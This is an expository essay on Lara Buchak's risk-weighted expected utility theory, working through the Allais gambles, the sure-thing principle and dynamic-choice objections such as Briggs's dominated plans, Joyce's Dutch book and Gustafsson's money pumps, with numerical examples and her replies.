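# Lara Buchak's defense of risk-weighted expected utility against independence and dynamic-choice objections

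## The theory and its break with the sure-thing principle

Normative decision theory is the study of how people ought to choose when they do not know what their choices will lead to. Its orthodox doctrine is expected utility theory. A person assigns a utility to each outcome, which measures how much she values it, and a probability to each state, which is one way the world might turn out to be. A gamble is an option whose outcome depends on the state. Its expected utility (EU) is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. According to the theory, rational people always prefer the gamble with the higher EU.

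In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak holds that rational people may maximize expected utility but need not, because they may also give extra weight to what happens in the worse states of a gamble. People who follow her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), sometimes violate the sure-thing principle, according to which a preference between two gambles should not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Most objections to her theory arise from that violation.

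### Two ways to dislike a gamble

Many people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. An expected utility theorist can explain this only by saying that the first $50 adds more utility than the second. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from her book, Buchak describes two people who both prefer the $50, but for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much out of the second $50 as the first, but he would rather be certain of $50 than risk having nothing. The expected utility explanation fits Alice but not Bob, who is bothered by the spread of the gamble as a whole, not the value of any particular sum.

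Many expected utility theorists are not concerned with Bob's psychology, as long as some utility function reproduces his choices. But a function that fits his choices about small gambles may make implausible predictions about large ones. Suppose somebody turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if she maximizes expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would refuse every such gamble. Buchak takes this as a sign that ordinary caution has a second source, which a utility function for money cannot capture.

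### The formula

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, introduces the rule with a man who must choose between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The stable job has utility 4. The start-up has four possible outcomes:

| How the start-up goes | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 0.50 | 4 |
| Great success | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazing success | 0.01 | 7 |

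Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives 4.01, so the start-up has a slightly higher expected utility. We can also calculate this by starting with the minimum and adding each possible gain, weighted by the chance of getting it. The man is certain of at least 1. He has a 0.8 chance of getting at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2, and a 0.01 chance of a further 1. The expected utility is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

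Laid out this way, expected utility is the worst outcome plus a series of possible improvements, and the weight on each improvement is the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak changes only the weights. She puts each of those probabilities through a risk function, r. For a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

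Here u is utility and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the man should take the stable job. If r is the square root of p, the start-up is worth about 4.88. A convex function, which curves upward like p², represents a risk-avoidant person, who discounts improvements more heavily the less likely they are.

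Ahmed's review of *Risk and Rationality* illustrates how much more such a person cares about the worse outcome than the better one. In its example, someone who values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p² can win or lose $1 on a coin flip. The flip is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2 to her, or minus 50 cents. She would become indifferent to taking it if the loss were reduced by 67 cents or if the prize were raised by $2.

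In Buchak's account, utilities express how much a person values outcomes, and probabilities express how likely she thinks the states are. The risk function r expresses how she pursues what she values when she cannot be sure of getting it, which is neither a desire nor a belief. It measures how willing she is to give up a good guaranteed minimum for a chance at something much better. Being cautious in this sense does not mean thinking bad states are more likely than they are, and it does not require disliking risk in itself.

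The economist John Quiggin published the theory's formula in 1982, before Buchak's book, under the name "anticipated utility". Economists call rules of this kind rank-dependent, because the weight on an outcome depends partly on its rank within the gamble. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak lets them be the person's own degrees of belief. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a related rule that puts weights directly on events, without separate probabilities. Buchak wanted belief and attitude to risk to be distinct parts of the theory, so that one could ask whether each was reasonable.

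Buchak also wanted a theory of how people should choose, whereas Quiggin described how they do choose. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, regards this as the main difference between the two theories, which are formally identical. He then generalizes the formula by letting the weights run to infinity instead of stopping at 1. This allows a person to rank gambles first by their worst (or best) outcome and, when those tie, still count every improvement in the other outcomes.

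### The Allais gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which no assignment of utilities fits most people's answers. In the version used here, a lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, and its outcomes are given in units of utility, or utils. The two people choosing, Eulalie and Rhoda, are characters Buchak borrowed from the philosopher Briggs for her reply in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Eulalie maximizes expected utility, while Rhoda maximizes risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with the risk function r(p) = p².

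| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's value | Eulalie's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 | 1090 |
| L3 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 12.1 | 110 |
| L4 | 0 | 2000 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Rhoda values L2 by starting with the worst outcome, 0, then adding 0.9801 × 1000 for the 0.99 chance of at least 1000 and 0.01 × 1000 for the 0.10 chance of 1000 more, which totals 990.1. She values L3 at 0.0121 × 1000 = 12.1 and L4 at 0.01 × 2000 = 20. So she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Eulalie prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3, each by 90 utils.

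On each of tickets 1 to 11, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. On tickets 12 to 100, L1 and L2 both pay 1000, and L3 and L4 both pay 0, so these tickets make no difference to the choice between L1 and L2 or between L3 and L4. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should therefore prefer L3 to L4, but Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 and does not prefer L3 to L4.

Her reversal comes from the weight she gives ticket 1. Moving from L1 to L2, she gains 1000 on tickets 2 to 11 and loses 1000 on ticket 1. The gain is worth 10 to her, but the loss lowers the gamble's value by 19.9, because ticket 1 is now the only ticket that pays nothing and its weight is 1 − r(0.99). Moving from L3 to L4, she makes the same exchange, and the gain is again worth 10. But 89 other tickets already pay nothing, so the weight on ticket 1 is only r(0.11) − r(0.10), and the loss lowers the value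 by 2.1. For Eulalie, the gain is worth 100 and the loss lowers the value by 10 in both cases.

Eulalie maximizes expected utility, so no choice of utilities would let her share both of Rhoda's preferences. If we label the three prizes bad, middling and good, she prefers L1 to L2 only if 0.11 × u(middling) is greater than 0.10 × u(good) + 0.01 × u(bad), and she prefers L4 to L3 only if 0.11 × u(middling) is less than that sum.

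### The sure-thing principle and independence

The statistician Leonard Savage made the sure-thing principle an axiom of his 1954 version of expected utility theory. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle exactly. If two gambles differ only within some event E, then replacing whatever they share outside E with anything else, the same for both, must not change the preference between them.

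Independence is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for gambles described only by their probabilities, and it is an axiom of the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must also prefer, for any C, a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. The probability p takes the place of the event E from Savage's version.

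The Allais preferences violate both the sure-thing principle and independence. Let M be a gamble that pays 2000 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. L1 pays 1000 for certain, which is the same as an 11% chance of 1000 and an 89% chance of 1000. L2 replaces the 11% chance of 1000 with an 11% chance of M. L3 and L4 are the same as L1 and L2, except that the 89% chance is of nothing instead of 1000. Independence requires Rhoda's preference between M and a sure 1000 to determine her choice in both pairs. She values M at (10/11)² × 2000, about 1653, so she prefers it to a sure 1000. She accordingly prefers L4 to L3, but she violates independence by preferring L1 to L2.

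### Buchak's case against the principle

A defender of the sure-thing principle can accuse Rhoda of valuing the same thing differently from one choice to the next, since 1000 utils on ticket 1 are 1000 utils whatever the other tickets pay. Buchak agrees that the value of an outcome is fixed, but denies that its contribution to the value of a gamble must be fixed too. A gamble is a means to a person's ends, and she thinks its worth as a means can depend on features of the whole gamble, such as its minimum or its spread. L1 guarantees 1000 utils and L2 guarantees nothing, which is a reason to prefer L1. That reason doesn't apply to the choice between L3 and L4, because neither guarantees anything.

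Buchak's theory reflects a view about means-end reasoning. Someone who knows how much she values each outcome, and how likely each option is to produce it, must still decide how to weigh a secure but modest result against a much better one that is less certain. Expected utility theorists hold that the only rational way is to go by the probability-weighted average of the values. Buchak thinks people may decide this for themselves, as they decide what to value. Her argument establishes that this is a further question, but not, by itself, that it has more than one rational answer. She leaves her opponents with the burden of explaining why everyone should go by the average.

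She does not give up the idea behind the principle entirely. Expected utility theorists often put it in terms of tradeoffs, and her example uses a fair coin. Suppose someone is indifferent within each of these pairs:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails, or $0 on heads and $170 on tails
- $110 on heads and $150 on tails, or $100 on heads and $170 on tails
- $10 on heads and $50 on tails, or $0 on heads and $70 on tails

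In the first two pairs, an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails, whether the $10 takes her from $0 to $10 or from $100 to $110, so the two increases seem to be worth the same to her. An expected utility theorist concludes that they must be interchangeable everywhere, and that she must therefore be indifferent between $110 on heads with $50 on tails and $100 on heads with $70 on tails. But in this last pair tails is now the worse side, and a cautious person may well refuse to take $20 from the worse side to add $10 to the better one. Anyone who values each dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓ will be indifferent in the three listed pairs but will value the options in the last pair at $70 and $80 respectively.

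Buchak's weaker condition requires such comparisons to hold only when all the gambles involved rank the states in the same order. Gambles that do so are called comonotonic, so the condition is named Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency. It permits Rhoda's choices because the Allais gambles rank the states differently: L2 is worse on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, while L3 is better on ticket 1 than on those. Another axiom requires her views about which events are likelier to stay the same however good or bad those events would be for her, which keeps caution distinct from pessimism. Together with the remaining axioms, these conditions guarantee that a person's preferences determine a single probability function, a single risk function, and her utilities up to the choice of scale.

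Ahmed objects that this restriction prevents Buchak from accepting, in general, the reasoning Savage used to illustrate the sure-thing principle. Savage's businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so surely he should buy it now. Buchak accepts such reasoning only when one option is at least as good as the other in every state, with states described as finely as possible. L1 and L2 do not meet this condition because L2 is better on ten tickets and worse on one.

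Ahmed thinks that whatever makes the state-by-state version attractive also supports the general one. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and someone offers you a choice of two bets on a coin toss. One gives you X on heads, the other gives you Y on heads, and both give the same consolation prize on tails. It seems obvious that you should choose the bet with X, yet REU theory permits choosing the other. The example has force, but it depends on lottery tickets being gambles themselves. If X and Y were plain outcomes, Buchak's state-by-state condition would already recommend the bet with X. Independence looks very plausible in Ahmed's case, but not in the Allais case to someone who finds the Allais preferences attractive.

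### The exchanges

In February 2014, *Buchak on risk and rationality* opened a series of blog posts on Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. Briggs, reviewing the book in 2015, found drawbacks on both sides and suggested that REU might supplement expected utility theory instead of competing with it. Later that year, the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published a fuller exchange, which grew partly out of a 2014 conference session on the book. In that exchange, Richard Pettigrew argued that one can redescribe REU maximizers as expected utility maximizers, Briggs argued that abandoning the sure-thing principle causes problems in sequences of choices and in simplifying large decisions, and Buchak replied to both.

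*Philosophical Studies* published a second round of discussion in 2017, with one commentary by James Joyce, another by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, and replies by Buchak. Thoma discussed the long run in the journal *Ethics* in 2019.

Much of the argument about sequences depends on how Rhoda makes and keeps plans. A plan is a set of choices, one for each decision point she might reach. At each point, a naive chooser takes the first step of the plan that looks best at that time, without predicting her later choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best option available now, given those predictions. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan at the start and keeps to it even when her later preferences differ.

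## Choices made in sequence: dominated plans, refused information and money pumps

Rhoda ranks L1 above L2, but she would change her mind if she learned that the ticket was one of 1 to 11. She would then be choosing between a sure 1000 and M, a 10/11 chance of 2000, and she prefers M. If she learned instead that the ticket was one of 12 to 100, she would be indifferent, because L1 and L2 both pay 1000 on those tickets.

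In 2015 Briggs turned this reversal into an argument against REU theory. A plan is dominated if some alternative gives a better outcome in every state. Briggs argues that REU theory sometimes permits a person to choose a dominated plan, and that choosing one is irrational.

### Briggs's two problems

Briggs writes L1+ and L2+ for L1 and L2 with one util added on every ticket. Rhoda values them at 1001 and 991.1.

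In Problem 1, Rhoda chooses between L1 and L2+. If she takes L1 and the ticket is between 1 and 11, she learns this and may switch to L2. Naive Rhoda takes L1 because the plan she ranks highest is to take it and keep it. But if she then learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, she switches. Her choices together give her exactly what L2 gives, when she could have had L2+, which gives one util more on every ticket.

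Sophisticated Rhoda foresees the switch and takes L2+ at the start, but in Problem 2 she refuses information that comes with a bonus. She can choose between L1 and L2 at once, or first learn whether the ticket is one of 1 to 11 and receive one util for listening, which turns her options into L1+ and L2+. She foresees that after listening she would choose L2+ if the ticket were one of 1 to 11, and that otherwise her choice would make no difference. Listening is therefore worth 991.1 to her, and taking L1 at once is worth 1000, so she takes L1. If she had listened and then chosen L1+, she would have had 1001 on every ticket instead of 1000. She would refuse any bonus below 9.9 utils for the same reason.

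| How Rhoda chooses | Result in Problem 1 | Result in Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naively | L2, which L2+ dominates | L2+ |
| Sophisticatedly | L2+ | L1, which L1+ dominates |
| Resolutely | L1 | L1+ |

If Rhoda is resolute, she avoids both traps by keeping to L1 or L1+ whatever she learns. Eulalie doesn't need to be resolute, because she values a plan by averaging its expected utilities within each event, weighted by the events' probabilities. Choosing the better option in each event she might learn of therefore gives her the best plan overall, so free information never makes her worse off by her own reckoning.

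### Whether the better plan is available

In her book, Buchak argued that L1+ is not available to sophisticated Rhoda, because before listening she cannot yet make the later choice, and after listening only part of L1+ is left to choose. Briggs answers that Rhoda can perform each step, first listening and then choosing L1+. In Briggs's view, a plan can be available to someone even if it is not available at any single time.

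In her 2015 reply, Buchak accepts premise 2 as long as the better plan was available to the person. Someone who pays full price for baseball tickets because she has no coupon does nothing wrong, although the coupon would have left her better off wherever she sat. So Buchak agrees that naive Rhoda is irrational, and that sophisticated Rhoda would be irrational too if L1+ were available to her. She thinks that whether it is available depends on what we take an agent to be.

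On the time-slice view, a person is a series of momentary selves, each of whom decides by her own preferences. Rhoda can influence her later self much as she can influence other people. She can set up rewards and penalties, remove options, or cultivate a desire to honor past wishes, but she cannot make the later choice herself. Sophisticated choice fits this view well, and L1+ is then available to nobody. On the whole-person view, the agent is the person who lasts through all the choices, and she chooses a plan. L1+ is then available, but it is puzzling why she would treat her own future choices as fixed facts to work around. She should pick the best plan and carry it out, which is resolute choice. Buchak does not decide between the two views. She argues that Briggs's objection combines sophisticated choice, which belongs to the time-slice view, with a notion of availability from the whole-person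 view.

She also imagines two people with Rhoda's preferences making the two choices. The first doesn't know whether the ticket is among 1 to 11 and decides whether to accept the information and the bonus. The second does know and picks between L1+ and L2+. Since the second would pick L2+ if the ticket were among 1 to 11, the first refuses the offer and takes L1. Both would have preferred accepting the offer and picking L1+. On the standard view in game theory, this outcome is unfortunate but neither player is irrational, because each does the best she can given what the other will do. A minority think the players ought to agree on the better pair of actions and each do her part. But these theorists usually favor resolute choice for single people too, and a resolute Rhoda gets L1+.

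This comparison suits Rhoda less well than it suits most pairs of players, who do badly together because they want different things. Rhoda's two selves have the same utilities and risk function, and differ only in what they know. Two selves of Eulalie in that position would never conflict. An expected utility theorist can therefore see the conflict as a defect in Rhoda's attitude to risk, even if neither self has made a mistake.

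Buchak considers a version of the argument against Rhoda's preferences instead of her choices. She replies that Rhoda prefers nothing that is worse by her own standards, since Rhoda ranks L1+ above L1. The argument would count against Rhoda's preferences only if we judged them by what she would do when choosing naively, and Buchak sees no reason to do that. She concedes that an REU theorist cannot accept both sophisticated choice and the claim that norms of rationality apply to a person over time. She suggests that anyone who thinks a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack may do best to accept resolute choice.

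### Joyce's Dutch book

In 2017 Joyce objected that REU maximizers are open to a Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes a person accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) sets out Joyce's example. Jacob values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him a 10-cent bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second will then offer him 50 cents to take the other side, so that he would owe $1 if the event occurred.

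The first bet, considered alone, is worth 0.09 × 100 = 9 cents to Jacob, so he will not pay 10 cents for it. The other side of the bet is worth −100 + 0.49 × 100 = −51 cents, so he will not take it for 50 cents. If he refuses both, he misses a certain gain of 40 cents.

Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the bets together if he knows that both are coming. Accepting either offer alone is worth −1 cent to him, refusing both is worth nothing, and accepting both is worth 40 cents. He therefore accepts the first bet as the first step of the best plan. Once he holds it, the second offer turns a gamble worth −1 cent into a sure 40 cents, so he will want to complete the plan, and even a sophisticated chooser gets the 40 cents.

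Joyce doubts that REU theory lets Jacob give up the first bet so cheaply. He calculates that giving away the bet, which Jacob bought for 9 cents, would cost Jacob 42 cents. Buchak answers that 42 cents is the cost of taking on the opposite risk without already holding the bet. Because Jacob already holds it, giving it up removes a risk, and he would hand it back for the 9 cents he paid.

If Jacob does not expect the second offer, he will refuse both bets and end up without the 40 cents. Buchak denies that this is irrational. Before he refuses the first bet, he doesn't know of any way to get free money, and afterwards there is none. If he thinks the second offer is possible, he should take its probability into account. With these numbers, and if the second offer does not depend on the event, a slightly more than 7% chance of receiving it is enough to make the first bet worth buying.

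Her reply works for Jacob because he never comes to prefer leaving his plan, but it does not help Rhoda in Problem 2, where the news changes which option she prefers.

### Gustafsson's money pumps

Philosophers and economists were using sequences of choices to defend independence well before Buchak's book. In 1988 Peter Hammond argued that rational people are sophisticated choosers and end up with the same gamble however a decision is divided into steps. Given some technical assumptions, only expected utility maximizers can meet both requirements. Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticized Hammond's argument and offered another in the style of a Dutch book over time.

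The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since developed several arguments of this kind. In a money pump, a person pays for something she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what choices she would face. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes one for people who violate independence. With Rhoda's numbers, the decision tree is as follows:

- **First choice:** Rhoda owns L1. She may swap it for L1−, which pays 999 on every ticket. If she does, she has no more choices to make.
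- **News:** If she keeps L1, she learns whether the ticket is one of 1 to 11. If it is not, she receives 1000.
- **Second choice:** If the ticket is one of 1 to 11, she may keep her certain 1000 or swap it for a 10/11 chance of 2000.

Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that she would make the second swap. If she kept L1 at the start, she would therefore end up with L2, worth 990.1, while L1− is worth 999. So she swaps L1 for L1−, although refusing both swaps would have given her one more util on every ticket. The tree resembles Briggs's Problem 2, except that Rhoda gives up a util she already has instead of turning down an extra one.

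Arguments that reason backward from the last choice often assume that people would stay rational even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this assumption here because Rhoda's swap ends the sequence. He does assume Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on the parts of the tree that the chooser can still reach from there. This principle rules out resolute choice, in which Rhoda would keep her 1000 at the second choice because of her earlier plan. Gustafsson also assumes that a set of preferences is irrational if, in some possible situation, having them forces someone to violate a requirement of rationality.

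Gustafsson answers the reply that the better plan is not available. His answer concerns people with cyclic preferences, but it applies equally to Rhoda. He grants that the first choice is rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they are why she cannot count on herself to refuse the second swap. Someone who holds the time-slice view can still resist this argument, because Gustafsson's requirement not to pay for what one could have kept applies to whole plans, and on that view none of Rhoda's selves ever chooses a whole plan.

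Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives another argument, which does not depend on Rhoda predicting her later choices. A fair coin determines which choice she faces. On heads, she chooses between L1− and L2. On tails, she chooses between L3 and L4−, which is L4 with one util less on every ticket. She takes L1− on heads (999 against 990.1) and L4− on tails (19 against 12.1). Before the toss, the chances are:

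| Plan | 5% chance | 50% chance | 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1− on heads, L4− on tails | 1999 | 999 | −1 |
| L2 on heads, L3 on tails | 2000 | 1000 | 0 |

Before the toss, Rhoda prefers taking L2 on heads and L3 on tails, worth 305, to taking L1− on heads and L4− on tails, worth 304. After the toss, she prefers L1− to L2 if the coin landed heads and L4− to L3 if it landed tails. Her favorite plan, worth about 308, is to take L1− on heads and L3 on tails, but to carry it out she would have to take L3 when she prefers L4−. So she cannot choose in line with her preferences both before and after the toss. Buchak could not avoid this problem by denying that the plan with the better prizes is preferable, since her theory implies that it is.

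### The case for and against resolute choice

An REU theorist who wants Rhoda to avoid these losses must let her act against the preferences she has when she chooses. In Problem 2, resolute Rhoda may learn that the ticket is one of 1 to 11 and still take L1+, worth 1001 to her, even though L2+ is now worth about 1654. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. He argues that a full description of the outcomes covers everything she cares about, so her preference for L2+ already takes everything into account. Whatever her reason for making the plan, he argues, following it no longer serves her ends.

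Briggs also suggests that the risk function might change with new information. Rhoda could then keep to L1 without acting against her preferences, but r(10/11) would have to fall from 0.83 to below 0.5 when she learned that the ticket was one of 1 to 11. If she had instead been choosing between L3 and L4 and received the same news, her remaining options would be the same, but to keep to L4 she would need r(10/11) to stay above 0.5. The new risk function would therefore have to depend on what she would have won on tickets 12 to 100, which she now knows were not drawn.

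Gustafsson objects to any escape from money pumps that relies on revising preferences. If people have to give up their preferences to avoid exploitation, he argues, then those preferences still seem irrational, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." This objection has less force against Briggs's suggestion than it may seem, because Rhoda would still prefer L1 to L2 at the start and would give up only the idea that she should use the same risk function whatever she learns.

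The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that possibilities that did not come about can still matter. He wrote that for people who violate independence, a risk they have borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant. Gustafsson would treat concern for such past risks as a concern with sunk costs.

Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives REU theorists a better reply. Instrumental rationality is taking good means to one's ends, so Thoma asks whether a person's ends include their preferences between gambles or only those between outcomes.

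Suppose Rhoda's ends include preferences between gambles. If the gambles that matter are those still open at each moment, sophisticated Rhoda serves her ends at every step, and departing from her earlier ranking is no failing. If the gambles that matter are those open at the start, she should keep to her plan, and nothing requires her to follow her later preference. Hammond's argument requires her both to keep to her earlier ranking and to follow her later preference, but these requirements make sense only on different accounts of her ends. Thoma adds that if preferences between gambles are ends, rationality no longer requires an agent to respect even state-by-state dominance. Someone who wanted certainty for its own sake could rationally choose a safe option that was worse in every state.

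If only preferences between outcomes count, paying for what one could have had for free is a real failure, because it leads to a worse outcome in every state. Thoma's example is Frieda, who prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If she learned that one of the eleven tickets that could win $1 million had come up, she would rather take the certain million. Knowing this, she would pay a small sum beforehand to bind herself to the $5 million gamble, though she could have stuck to it for nothing.

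But Thoma argues that if only outcomes count, rationality often leaves open how to rank gambles. Suppose the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats. It can keep 40 cookies or trade them for a coin flip that might win it 100, and neither choice is clearly the better way to get cookies. By the same reasoning, at the later choice Frieda may rationally take the gamble she likes less, as long as it isn't an extreme risk. She then avoids the loss while still violating the sure-thing principle. Her preferences between outcomes never change, unlike those of someone resisting temptation, who must settle for an outcome she now likes less.

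Gustafsson holds that a considered preference between two gambles binds a person when she chooses, and Thoma denies it. If Gustafsson is right, resolute choice is irrational and the money pump succeeds. Thoma's view is the more natural one for Buchak, who holds that one gamble can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some state, and so takes reasons for choosing to come from outcomes. But if Buchak accepts it, she can no longer excuse sophisticated Rhoda for turning down the free util, as she was willing to do in 2015. She must also argue for Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, since Thoma holds that any proposed requirement on preferences between gambles needs an argument if it goes beyond state-by-state dominance and the exclusion of extreme attitudes to risk. Thoma's argument defends Rhoda against the charge of irrationality, but it does not support Buchak's further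 claim that every rational person maximizes REU.

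## How outcomes, parts of gambles and whole gambles get their values

Eulalie can value each part of a gamble separately, where a part is what the gamble yields within one event, and then average the results. Rhoda can't use this method because her weights depend on how outcomes rank in the whole gamble. Her critics think this dependence causes problems even when she makes only a single choice.

### Redescribing the outcomes

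An expected utility theorist might deny that Rhoda's choices conflict with the theory. Winning nothing in L2, after turning down a sure 1000, may be worse for her than winning nothing in L4. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and her choices may then maximize expected utility.

In her book, Buchak posed a dilemma for this strategy. If theorists may divide outcomes as finely as they like and give them any utilities, they can fit Rhoda's choices to many utility functions and to any probabilities, so they can no longer infer from her choices what she values or believes. If they accept enough limits to prevent this, Buchak argued, they cannot assign the utilities consistently.

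Pettigrew, in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, his article for the 2015 exchange, found a consistent assignment. He counts an outcome separately for each gamble it belongs to, and calculates its new utility from Rhoda's own formula. Buchak illustrates his method with a gamble over four events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
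| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| New utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| New utility if every original is 3 lower | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| New utility if every original is 5 lower | −3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Rhoda's weight on the worst outcome is 1 − r(0.7) = 0.51. This is 1.7 times the outcome's probability, so its new utility is 1.7 × 3 = 5.1. Her weight on the two middle outcomes is 1.1 times their combined probability, and her weight on the best outcome is 0.4 times its probability. The ordinary expected utility calculated from the new utilities is 4.14, which is also the REU of the original gamble.

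Pettigrew pools outcomes of equal utility, which improves on a similar method Buchak had considered. That method treated events 2 and 3 separately, even though their outcomes are equally good. It gave them new utilities of 6 and 4.5 if event 2 came first in the ranking, but 5 and 6.5 if event 3 did, and nothing determines which comes first. Buchak accepts that pooling solves this problem.

Buchak's new objection is that Pettigrew's utilities do not rank outcomes in a stable order. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so lowering all the original utilities by 3 does not change the preferences they represent. But it moves the outcome of event 1 from above that of event 4 to below it in Pettigrew's ranking, and lowering them by 5 puts the outcome of event 4 at the top. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes Rhoda prefers, Pettigrew's utilities cannot represent it. Buchak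 thinks this happens because each of his utilities combines how much Rhoda values an outcome with how much weight she gives to its place in the gamble.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that the correct description of an outcome is by default a list of material goods and that every fuller description is a "redescription". His view supports including Rhoda's disappointment at having turned down a sure thing, if she feels it. It does not justify the particular utilities Pettigrew assigns, at least as a measure of what she wants. A theorist who uses utilities only to reproduce choices can accept the changes in ranking, but such a theorist does not object to Rhoda's preferences either, because those preferences are rational by the standards of expected utility theory if the redescription succeeds.

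### Values as estimates

Pettigrew's other argument does count against Rhoda. He treats the value a person puts on a gamble as an estimate of the utility it will yield. He proves that if Rhoda's values are not expected utilities, some set of values that are would be closer to the truth in every state. He measures distance from the truth by adding up the squared errors in her values and probabilities.

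Buchak shows how this works with a fair coin. A bet on heads pays 100 utils on heads and nothing on tails, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting gives 50 either way. Rhoda values each bet at 0.25 × 100 = 25, and Eulalie values each at 50. If the coin lands heads, their errors are as follows:

| Estimate of | Rhoda's estimate | Squared error | Eulalie's estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
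| Bet on heads | 25 | 5,625 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Bet on tails | 25 | 625 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Not betting | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Truth of "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Truth of "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 6,250.5 | | 5,000.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the errors for the two bets change places and the totals stay the same. So Eulalie's estimates are closer to the truth whichever way it lands.

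Rhoda's choice is still not dominated, because she declines to bet and neither bet would leave her better off in both states. If the only options were the bet on heads and not betting, her estimates would also be closer than Eulalie's if the coin landed tails. Someone using expected utility could still have closer estimates than Rhoda's in both states, but only by valuing the bet at about 25 and therefore putting the probability of heads at about 25%, although the coin is fair. Buchak leaves readers to decide how much this matters.

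Buchak's main reply is that ranking gambles is different from estimating what they will yield. Rhoda knows that the bet on heads will pay 100 or nothing, and that it pays 50 on average. When she values it at 25, she ranks it equal to a sure 25 as a means to her ends. The closeness of her value to the actual payoff would matter here only if it produced the right ranking, and she and Eulalie disagree about which ranking is right. Anyone who measures closeness by counting errors about good and bad outcomes equally assumes that Eulalie is right.

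Buchak concedes that an REU theorist cannot describe people as trying to estimate the values of gambles accurately if accuracy has nothing to do with how good an outcome is compared with the others. Pettigrew's theorem therefore has force mainly for those who already think of a gamble's value as an estimate.

### What a part of a gamble is worth

Briggs objects that the same part of a gamble is worth different amounts to Rhoda in different settings. The example is again L2+, which pays 1 util on ticket 1 and 2,001 utils on tickets 2 to 11. Once Rhoda knows the ticket is one of these eleven, L2+ is worth about 1,653.9 utils to her.

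Before the news, the part of L2+ on tickets 1 to 11 is worth the fixed sum x that could replace it and leave the value of L2+ at 991.1. The other tickets pay 1001, so x + 0.7921 × (1001 − x) = 991.1, and x is about 953.4. (Briggs's article gives the two values as 991.1 and 979, but these are arithmetical slips, and the correct values are further apart.) A sure 1001 on tickets 1 to 11 is therefore better than this part of L2+ before the news and worse after it, which is why Rhoda changes her mind in Briggs's two problems.

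Changing what the other tickets pay can also change the part's value to Rhoda. If tickets 12 to 100 paid 1 util instead of 1001, she would value the same part at about 1,653.9 even before she learned anything. Eulalie values it at about 1,819.2 in all these cases.

Buchak does not regard the lack of a fixed value as a defect in itself, but Briggs's complaint is practical. A grand-world problem describes a decision with everything that matters to the person, which is too much for anyone to think through. People instead work with small-world problems, which describe the same decision with only a few features. Eulalie, unlike Rhoda, can simplify by replacing any part of a gamble with its expected utility and still get the same answer.

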